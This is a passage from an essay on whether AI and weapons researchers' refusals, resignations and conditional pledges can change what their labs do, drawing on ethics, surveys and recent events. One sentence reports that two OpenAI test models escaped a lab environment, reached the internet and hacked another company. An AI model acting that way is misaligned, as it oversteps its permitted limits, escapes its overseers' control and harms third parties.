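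Dean left Google in August for a start-up, although Turner says Pichai tried to keep him. On 5 August Turner updated his essay to credit Dean with honouring his pledge, while noting that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal. That credit is generous because Dean may have left for unrelated reasons, even though leaving ended any support he was giving to the Pentagon's use of Gemini. And if Turner is right that the pledge required Dean to leave once Google signed, Dean had been breaking it for more than three months.

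## Does refusing matter if someone else will do the work?

If Google had refused in April 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, seven other companies would still have agreed to do so. Similarly, when an engineer refuses a project, her manager can usually give it to a colleague, so her refusal may change only who does the work.

### The argument for taking the job

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill measures what a worker achieves by comparing her with the person who would otherwise have had her job. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week, not ten.

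MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If an engineer turns down a job at a petrochemical company, someone else takes it and the company emits just as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, she might emit slightly less than her replacement would have, and she can give away much of her salary. He concludes that an altruist can often do better by taking a lucrative but controversial job, such as some work in the arms industry, though he excludes "reprehensible" jobs like drug dealing.

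The argument against refusing is even stronger if people refuse on moral grounds, because their replacements will tend to have fewer scruples and may do the work more recklessly or keep quiet about its faults. The history of SDI gives this some support, since much of the technical evidence that damaged the programme in Congress came from people still working on it.

One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler was in charge. A junior engineer who worked slowly on purpose would have to deceive her colleagues, and her manager could replace her. MacAskill also accepts that people in such jobs may burn out or adopt their colleagues' values. One remedy he suggests is to declare your intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be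 embarrassing. A pledge puts the same pressure on people who refuse the work.

### Replacements are rarely identical

Even in MacAskill's example, the charity's second-choice candidate saves one fewer life each week. If the work is harmful, a less able replacement does less harm, which is a reason to refuse. He also notes that controversial jobs often have to pay more because fewer people want them, so refusals can make the work more expensive.

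80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, later scaled back its use of the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it said that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. It suggested asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and said that anyone claiming a job made little difference would need a much more detailed analysis.

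A replacement may also take months to find. That delay matters most if something else is due to happen in the meantime. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two years to suggest rules on autonomous weapons, so delaying a weapon by a year could mean it arrives after the rules instead of before them. If the talks fail again, the same delay matters much less.

### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case in which refusing seems to do no good. In the abridged text in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses,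 the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research "with greater zeal".

A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, would apparently tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does". Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* (2013) quotes Williams's complaint that such theories are "basically indifferent" to whether I do something or merely allow it to result from what I do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) uses the term "negative responsibility" for the doctrine Williams attacked, which makes people answerable for what others do. If Williams is right, a physicist who refused SDI money had a reason to do so even if refusing had no effect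 on the programme.

One reply is that George is being squeamish and keeps his own hands clean while someone else does more harm. Williams thought that people who say this add no new consideration. They only invite George to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, and whether he should is the point in dispute. But Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other famous case, a captain offers to free nineteen prisoners if a visitor named Jim shoots the twentieth, and will otherwise have all twenty killed. According to MacAskill, Williams agreed that Jim should probably shoot. An engineer confident of preventing many deaths by staying on a weapons project might likewise have to stay.

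MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that George has a reason to refuse, but thinks many other people don't. Some have no deep commitment against the work. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake, such as a climate campaigner who won't work for an oil company even though her donations would do more for the climate than her refusal. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but used his wages to support Karl Marx. This argument works well for people whose only aim is to reduce total harm, but less well for George if he objects to making chemical weapons himself, since no donation would change what he did at the laboratory.

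George's case is also an imperfect guide to pledges, because he refuses alone. Williams dismissed the idea that George's choice might set an example to others, partly because George was not in a sufficiently public position. People who sign a pledge, by contrast, deliberately put themselves in a public position.

### Two examples with numbers

Suppose a weapons programme needs 100 researchers and 1,000 people are qualified. If 57 per cent of those qualified refuse, the same share that signed the SDI pledge in the top 20 physics departments, 430 remain. That is still more than four times as many as the programme needs, so the refusals would not stop it.

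One researcher's refusal leaves a post empty only if at least 900 of the other 999 refuse too. If she expects about 57 per cent of them to refuse, she can be almost certain that her refusal won't leave a post empty. Yet if all 1,000 refused, the programme would end. Parnas had this in mind when he said that SDI depended on many people like him choosing to work on it. This is a good reason to organise, but it doesn't help much if the organisers have no realistic prospect of persuading more than 900 people to refuse.

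The number of filled posts doesn't measure how well people do the work. Suppose the programme would have hired the best 100 researchers, and researchers of every ability are equally likely to refuse. Only about 43 of the best 100 would be willing, and the programme would have to go down to roughly the 233rd-best candidate to fill its posts. This might hardly matter for routine work, but if most new ideas usually come from the ten best people, losing five or six of them could do serious damage.

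The example also assumes that everyone who is qualified and willing is available. If only one in five would take the job at the pay on offer, the programme starts with 200 candidates. After 57 per cent of those refuse, it has 86 and must pay more to attract another 14. If it has to raise all 100 salaries from $200,000 to $220,000, that adds $2 million a year, a very small sum for a programme the size of SDI.

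But the pledge might not affect recruitment at all. The 570 people who refuse could all be among the 800 who would never have taken the job, which would leave the programme with the same 200 candidates. Their refusal could still reduce the programme's prestige, since SDIO wanted famous universities involved partly to impress Congress.

Suppose a project depends on 12 people with rare skills, who together would finish it in a year. If five refuse, the other seven need about 20 and a half months, assuming they can divide the work evenly. If the employer finds five equally good replacements and has them working after six months, the delay is only two and a half months. But if one of the five who refused was the only person who could do an essential step, the project can't be finished until someone else learns to do it.

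Five out of 12 is 42 per cent, a smaller share than in the first example, but their refusal slows the work more because the employer has no spare candidates. This example leaves out the employer's other options. The employer could offer the five a large bonus, redesign the project to need fewer specialists, or buy the missing part from another company. The seven who stay could also demand more money. A delay is likely, then, but it may be short.

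### How many researchers would refuse?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct answer. It surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of company staff that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran a few months later. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares that survey with one by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The newest figures are from *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which asked computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches.

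| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, autumn 2019 | 524 of 3,030 researchers | Other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
| Aiken and colleagues, spring 2020 | 160 of about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies | Working on AI projects with Pentagon funding | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under 25% negative |
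| RAND, 2021 | 1,178 software engineers | Comfort with AI using lethal force unsupervised | 71% uncomfortable |
| Abdalla and colleagues, published 2026 | 90 final-year students and recent graduates | Military use of their own labour | 48% unconcerned, 30% concerned or strongly concerned |

The machine learning researchers' answers depended heavily on the type of work. Only 20 per cent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

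Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Three-quarters said they would avoid the work, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31 per cent of all the researchers, which implies that roughly 55 per cent of the whole group would avoid the work. That is close to the 57 per cent in the first example, so an employer could probably still find enough people unless it needed specific individuals.

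These figures may overstate the resistance inside companies. Academics replied at a higher rate than others, and few universities were likely to start building autonomous weapons. The question also combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

Company staff were less inclined to leave. Aiken and colleagues showed each person one of several imaginary Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those shown a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it. Only 19 people were shown a project on augmented reality headsets for American soldiers, and eight of them (42 per cent) were willing to work on it. Across the experiment, the least popular responses were resigning or threatening to resign, joining a public protest and speaking out publicly against the bid. People who disliked a battlefield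 project mostly said they would avoid working on it.

The two surveys don't contradict each other, because one covered an AI headset and the other covered autonomous weapons. The company survey can't show how common these views were, because only 4 per cent of those invited replied. (CSET later gave different figures, 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4 per cent.) RAND asked engineers what they were comfortable with, not what they would do, and its response rate was 1.1 per cent.

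Only 17 per cent of the professionals CSET surveyed said they always knew who was funding their projects. This less noticed result may matter more for pledges, because people can't refuse work for the Pentagon if they don't know the Pentagon is paying for it.

Other considerations often outweighed the students' ethical concerns. On average, they ranked pay first and ethics last among six reasons for choosing a job. When students had applied to a company despite worrying about something it did, Abdalla and colleagues showed them examples of it. Only 55 per cent then said they were less likely to apply. Many students argued that the company would hire somebody else. Those worried about military work often said it depended on their team, and one would still have applied to a company that sold cloud services to the armed forces.

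The students also underestimated how many others shared their concerns. Thirty per cent were concerned about military use of their labour, but the students guessed that only 17 per cent of their field was. If the same is true inside companies, some people may be keeping quiet because they wrongly think they are alone. The sample is small, though, and students looking for a first job are in a weaker position than experienced researchers.

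The students' job applications were real choices, but none of these surveys tracked whether employees refused work their employer had taken on. After Google signed its classified contract, about a thousand employees signed a letter, but only a few publicly linked their resignations to the deal. This isn't a fair test of the 31 per cent, because Google had agreed to terms that allowed autonomous weapons but had not announced a project to build them. Others may have left quietly or moved to different work. Still, the gap is large enough that organisers should not treat survey answers as a forecast of resignations.

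### What gives lab staff leverage now?

Alex Turner thought that ten hard-to-replace researchers, or even Jeff Dean alone, would have more influence over Google than a hundred ordinary engineers. He thought the company had plenty of engineers but depended on a few people to lead its AI work. The very high pay of AI specialists and Google's attempt to keep Dean are evidence that companies value such people highly. But Turner's claim that Dean alone could have stopped the contract is conjecture, since nobody knows whether Dean threatened to leave.

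The Maven protest also suggests he may have underrated ordinary engineers. The nine who refused to build the air gap were replaceable, but they encouraged thousands of colleagues to protest. Google's response to the 2026 letter suggests such protests have less effect now.

Layoffs have probably weakened the position of ordinary engineers further. Laura Nolan, the former Google engineer, told Beatrice Nolan that companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. Some students told Abdalla and colleagues that they were desperate for any job in computing. These accounts of insecurity are believable, but nobody has measured how much less willing it makes people to refuse work. They are also weak evidence about senior researchers, whom rival labs still want to hire.

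There is much better evidence that rivals will take a contract, as Palantir did with Maven. But companies are not perfectly replaceable. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests it expected switching to take time.

Staff could make it harder to replace those who refuse by refusing at several companies at once. *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in February 2026 two coalitions of workers, including employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked their companies to join Anthropic in rejecting the Pentagon's demands. They were right to ask across the industry, but the request didn't stop any of the four companies from accepting any lawful use of their AI.

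AI may change the position of lab staff more than any of this. It now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that protests like the one that ended Google's work on Maven become harder to mount as automation reduces the number of staff. If nine engineers refused to build a security feature today, their manager could perhaps give much of the job to AI agents.

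How much work AI does at the labs is well established, but its effect on staff leverage is still mostly conjecture. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Those at leading AI companies said they regularly discussed with colleagues the possibility of AI repeatedly improving itself, while academics were consistently sceptical. The interviews are evidence of what researchers expect from the technology, but they don't measure how much bargaining power researchers have lost.

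Automation could also give some staff more leverage and others less. If AI did half of each person's work on the project that depends on 12 specialists, six people could finish on time, so five refusals would cause no delay. If AI instead did everything except one step that only three people understood, most of the staff would lose their leverage, but each of those three could hold up the project by refusing, at least until AI could do that step too.

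## How would a conditional pledge work at an AI lab, and has one been tried?

A dozen specialists may all be willing to leave a lab over the same decision and still all stay, because none knows what the others will do. Anyone who leaves alone gives up a job and probably changes nothing. A conditional pledge with a participation threshold and an event trigger is meant to solve this problem.

### Drafting the promise

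Suppose some researchers fear that their company will let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. They might sign this:

> If at least 12 of the 40 people on the attached list sign by 1 March, and the company later supplies a model for classified military work under a contract that does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons, I will resign within 30 days.

The pledge takes effect only if twelve people sign (the participation threshold) and the company takes a Pentagon contract (the event trigger). Without the trigger, the signers would have to resign as soon as the twelfth person signed, even if the company never took such a contract. Without the threshold, one person might sign and have to resign alone.

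Someone has to keep the names secret until 12 people have signed. If the organisers published each name as it came in, the first signer would expose herself before she knew whether anyone would join her. A law firm could check that each signer works at the company, tell the signers how many people have signed, and reveal the names only when the twelfth person signs. If the deadline passed with 11 names, the firm would destroy the list. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, uses a similar idea and passes reports on only when more than one person has named the same attacker.

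The company has to hear about the pledge before it makes its decision, since a threat it doesn't know about can't influence it.

Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and signers may disagree. Google's 2026 contract, for example, said only that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's technology for autonomous weapons, which one signer might have read as a ban and another might not. The signers could name an outside lawyer in advance to settle such disputes. Or they could promise to resign unless the company publishes a binding ban by a certain date, so that they could act if it published nothing. The researchers who boycotted KAIST similarly put the burden on the university, though they settled for a mere assurance.

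Finally, the signers have to agree on what they will do. Refusing one task is the smallest sacrifice, but a manager can often give the task to someone else. Stopping work for a few months does more damage, and some people could take the time as leave. Resigning usually puts the most pressure on the company, but a signer can do it only once and then has no influence inside it. Signers could therefore act in stages, refusing the military work on the first day and resigning a month later if the company had not reversed its decision.

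### Assurance contracts

Economists call a conditional pledge like this an assurance contract, a promise that binds only if enough other people join. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed conditional pledges of money in 1989 for goods such as street lighting, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they have paid. Each person offers a sum, and the organiser returns the money if the total doesn't cover the cost. They showed that this scheme can raise just enough, provided that people know what the lighting is worth to each other and reason carefully about what the others will do.

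In 1998 Alex Tabarrok proposed an improvement, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people offer to contribute, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who did. In the simplest case, where the project needs everybody to contribute, joining is each person's best choice whatever the others do.

A pledge to resign differs from these schemes because nobody can guarantee a resignation in advance, whereas a crowdfunding site can collect the money up front. A signer could leave a signed resignation letter with the lawyers, but she could still withdraw it, or the company could offer her the job back.

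### Forty researchers and a threshold of twelve

Suppose 40 key researchers oppose a decision by their company. Each would gain 15 if the decision were stopped and lose 10 by leaving, in whatever units they like. The company will back down if it believes that 12 of them will leave.

A researcher who leaves alone loses 10 and stops nothing. If eleven others leave too and the company then backs down, she still loses 10 but gains 15, so she comes out 5 ahead. All twelve would be better off, but without a pledge, each would leave only if she trusted the other eleven to leave too.

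A pledge with a threshold of 12 binds them only if at least 12 people sign. If 12 sign and the company believes them, it backs down and everyone gains 15 without leaving.

But the company may not believe them. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it goes ahead anyway, and that if it does, the decision is final and the signers leave as they pledged. A signer then averages four-fifths of 15 minus one-fifth of 10, which is 10. A colleague who let the others sign averages four-fifths of 15, which is 12, because she never has to leave.

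| How many others sign | Her result if she signs | Her result if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 or more | 10 | 12 |

The threshold removes the fear of acting alone, since she loses nothing by signing a pledge that fails. But she is still tempted to let others sign, because if 12 colleagues are going to sign anyway, she does better by keeping her name off the list.

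She doesn't know how many others will sign. Signing leaves her 10 better off if exactly 11 others sign, and 2 worse off if at least 12 do. So a purely selfish researcher should sign only if the chance that exactly 11 others sign is more than a fifth of the chance that 12 or more do. If each of the other 39 has a 30 per cent chance of signing, independently of the rest, those chances are about 14 and 52 per cent, and signing is just worthwhile. If each has a 50 per cent chance, 12 or more will almost certainly sign, the chance that exactly 11 do is only 0.3 per cent, and she shouldn't sign. A pledge that looks certain to succeed could therefore lose the signatures it needs.

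People are not usually this calculating, and many would feel bad about letting a colleague take the risk for them. Still, the organisers might try to remove the temptation. A threshold of 40 would make every signature essential, but then one person on holiday could make the pledge fail. Under Tabarrok's bonus, the organisers would pay each signer 1 if fewer than 12 signed. That would give her a reason to sign even when she expected the pledge to fail, but she would still prefer to stay out once 12 others had signed.

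### If the company calls the bluff

Once the company has gone ahead for good, the signers have lost the 15 whether they leave or stay. Those who leave lose another 10, while those who stay break a public promise and might face shame, colleagues' contempt and less influence the next time. A signer therefore leaves only if breaking her word would be worse for her than losing another 10.

If a job offer from somewhere else means she would lose only 3 by leaving instead of 10, she leaves as long as she would lose more than 3 by breaking her word.

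The company therefore shouldn't just count signatures. Suppose 20 people sign, and each outcome is scored by how bad it would be for them. Breaking the promise scores 12 for eight signers and 5 for the other twelve, while leaving scores somewhere in between for everyone. Only the eight would leave, so a company that knows this goes ahead. But if another employer offers jobs to all 20, and this lowers the score for leaving to 3, all 20 would leave. The company then backs down, and nobody has to take the offer.

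The company could also approach the signers one by one. Suppose 14 people have signed and breaking the promise would leave each of them worse off by 12. Even with that penalty included, they prefer leaving to staying by only 2, so a retention bonus worth slightly more than 2 would keep any of them. The company needs to keep only three to bring the number who leave down to 11. Alex Turner feared something like this at Google, so he wanted a plan that depended on Jeff Dean alone.

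The drafters would have to decide whether the remaining 11 were then free to stay. If they were, the company could cancel the pledge by paying three people. If they weren't, 11 people would have to leave without achieving anything. The best protection is probably to recruit well over 12 signers, since with 20 the company would have to persuade nine to stay.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

The closest real case was at OpenAI and did not involve weapons. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the president, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned the same day, according to GeekWire's account, which was based on court filings. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening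 to resign too, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The signers wanted every director to resign, after appointing two new independent directors and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would run. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes them as saying they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their terms. The letter had an event trigger, but its wording was between a hint and a promise, and it gave no date. It also had no participation threshold, which hardly mattered once 97 per cent of the staff had signed.

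Leaving also carried unusually little financial risk. Microsoft had assured all the staff that it had jobs for them, and they cited this assurance in the letter. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the subsidiary over the weekend. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire everyone and match their pay and the OpenAI equity they had not yet received. That is about $32 million per employee, though the staff may not have known Microsoft's estimate when they signed.

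OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares to Thrive Capital and possibly other investors, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) described the sale as all but dead unless Altman came back. Employees would lose it whether they stayed under the old board or left for Microsoft, so it gave them a strong reason to want Altman back but no reason to stay without him.

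The threat may still have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), relaying a Business Insider report, says current and former employees disliked the idea of working for Microsoft, which they saw as slow and bureaucratic. But the directors could not safely assume that most of the signers would stay. Senior people had already resigned, and if even half the signers had followed them, OpenAI would have lost almost half its staff.

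Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, so the signers did not get everything they asked for. But they got their chief executive back within five days of his dismissal, and the mass move to Microsoft never happened.

Other people were pressing the board too. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that OpenAI's investors were trying to bring Altman back. His text messages show Microsoft's executives vetting candidates for the new board. The letter was probably still decisive, or close to it, because Microsoft's offer could frighten the directors only if the staff looked ready to accept it.

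The signers were trying to bring Altman back, not to make AI safer, and they accused the directors of lacking competence and judgement. Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. They later testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which McCauley found "extremely concerning". Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the staff had used their power against the people whose job was to oversee the company's management.

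This makes the letter good evidence that a lab will give way when nearly all its staff credibly threaten to leave, but much weaker evidence about a safety pledge. In 2023 the signers' financial interests and loyalties both favored signing. A researcher who resigned over safety would usually lose money and have no equivalent of Microsoft to go to. A rival lab might gladly hire everyone who walked out, but if they had left because AI was advancing too fast, doing the same work for the rival would defeat the purpose. Signers who objected to one military contract could more easily find an employer that had refused it.

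### A letter with more than a thousand signers and no refusal

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's systems. The signers warned that automating AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone could understand or control them, and said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

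The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. As the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates their request.

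It was a petition, like the laboratory scientists' letter of 1986. The signers didn't promise to refuse or stop any work, or to leave if the government ignored them.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day it appeared and counted 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The many senior signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and then signed the letter demanding his return, also signed.

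The signatories were a small share of the workforce. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the signatures with LinkedIn's staff counts and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and DeepMind.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing therefore did not mean opposing management at those two companies. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some probably signed before they knew what their employers would say, and others may have had different reasons. But if so many people want anonymity to sign a request to the government, organisers should expect far more reluctance over a public promise to stop work.

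Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the wording was too soft. He thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from models that hack companies to machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because it let people with very different fears sign the same text. That ambiguity works for a petition, but in a pledge it would leave the signers arguing about whether they had to resign.

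At least two of the signers resigned within months. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over the risks of AI, and Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October over the Pentagon contract. The letter did not commit either of them to resign, and they left separately.

### Proposals for a safety pledge

There appears to be no public record of a conditional safety pledge by AI lab staff. The most detailed proposal is *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, whose author hoped someone else would take it up.

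Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for a set number of months if a set number of employees at every leading lab promised the same. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

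The organisers would first survey lab employees to find out whether they would accept any version of the pledge. If so, they would build a secure website where people signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would keep the names confidential until the pledge took effect, but would publish a running count for each lab, with the labs labelled only A, B, C and so on. The author thinks these counts would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, because they would show how many people were ready to make a sacrifice, which an ordinary open letter doesn't show. If hardly anyone signed, the author adds, governments would have evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

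The pledge has a participation threshold but no event trigger, so signers would stop work as soon as there were enough of them, whatever the labs had done. This avoids arguments about whether a company's conduct has triggered the stoppage. But no company could avert the stoppage by behaving better, so the pledge would be of little use for bargaining. It would mainly delay the labs' work and alarm the public.

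The threshold is also hard to meet because it applies to each lab separately. The provisional list has seven labs, including Elon Musk's xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If six labs had hundreds of signers and the seventh had none, nobody would stop. When thezvi went through the signers of the July letter, xAI was the one conspicuous absence. If few of its staff would sign a petition, they are unlikely to join a walkout in the numbers required. The rule does protect signers from handing the lead to a less careful rival, which is presumably its purpose. Dropping the Chinese labs and xAI would make the threshold much easier to reach, but some people would then refuse to sign.

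One commenter on the proposal raised a different worry, that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. The author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but that a walkout might soon have little effect. AI now does more of the labs' research than it did then, so the worry has grown.

DeepMind employees in London who wanted a union because of the company's military contracts have talked about "research strikes". Such a strike would resemble a conditional pledge in timing and purpose, but it would be about military work rather than safety.

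### What stands in the way

A safety trigger is harder to write than one about a contract. "If the company races recklessly" would leave every signer free to decide that it hadn't. A better trigger would be the company releasing a model without the safeguards that its own published policy requires. But companies rewrite their policies, as Google did in 2025, so the pledge would have to cite the version from a particular date. Management could then look for ways to keep going without technically breaking that version. The severity of the breach matters too, because nobody will believe that researchers would quit over a minor lapse, and if they wait for a disaster, leaving may no longer help.

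Even a precise trigger is useless if the signers can't tell when it has occurred. Google's staff learned of its classified contract from the press and from each other. Dangerous test results can be just as hard to find out about, since the rest of the company may not know what one team has found. An outside arbiter would know even less, and an employee who passed on the evidence might break a confidentiality agreement.

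In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, protested in a letter quoted by The Hill that "broad confidentiality agreements" blocked them from voicing their concerns, except to the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked the companies not to forbid criticism about risks.

The month before, OpenAI's exit terms had shown how expensive it could be to speak out after leaving. Departing staff had 60 days to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or they would lose equity they had already earned. Those who signed still needed OpenAI's permission to join the sales where they could cash out. OpenAI backed down after the terms became public. But a lab with similar terms could make pledge signers choose between keeping their money and explaining why they had resigned. If they stayed silent, outsiders would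 learn very little from their resignations.

Equity makes leaving costly even without such terms. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. He left with none, he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios contrasted him with researchers, mostly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares vested. People who wait for their next batch of shares may never find a good time to leave, because another usually follows. An organiser could gather signers whose shares have already vested, but that would exclude many recent recruits.

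Immigration rules also make quitting riskier for foreign researchers. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after a job ends. An American non-profit research institute could help, since it can sponsor such workers without waiting for the annual lottery. But it would need real work for them, perhaps for dozens of people arriving in the same week.

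Employers might also retaliate before anyone resigns. The walkout proposal identifies no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a lab, because even a message to a company email address could alert the company. A law firm could check payslips instead, but it would then hold a list of names that the lab's managers would want. American labour law lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, and it generally does not protect supervisors who organise. The researchers who are hardest to replace, and so have the most leverage, often lead teams, which would leave some of them less protected than their colleagues.

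If the pledge survives all this, the company can still make a partial offer. It might propose contract language like Google's, which would satisfy only some signers, or promise a review and hope that people lose interest. It could also wait. Some signers would change jobs, and AI might take over enough of the others' work that the company could manage without them. The signers could limit the delay by giving the pledge an end date and renewing it with a new list of names. They would also need to agree beforehand on who can accept an offer for them. OpenAI's staff demanded in their letter that every director resign, but they didn't say whether they would accept anything less, and one director stayed.
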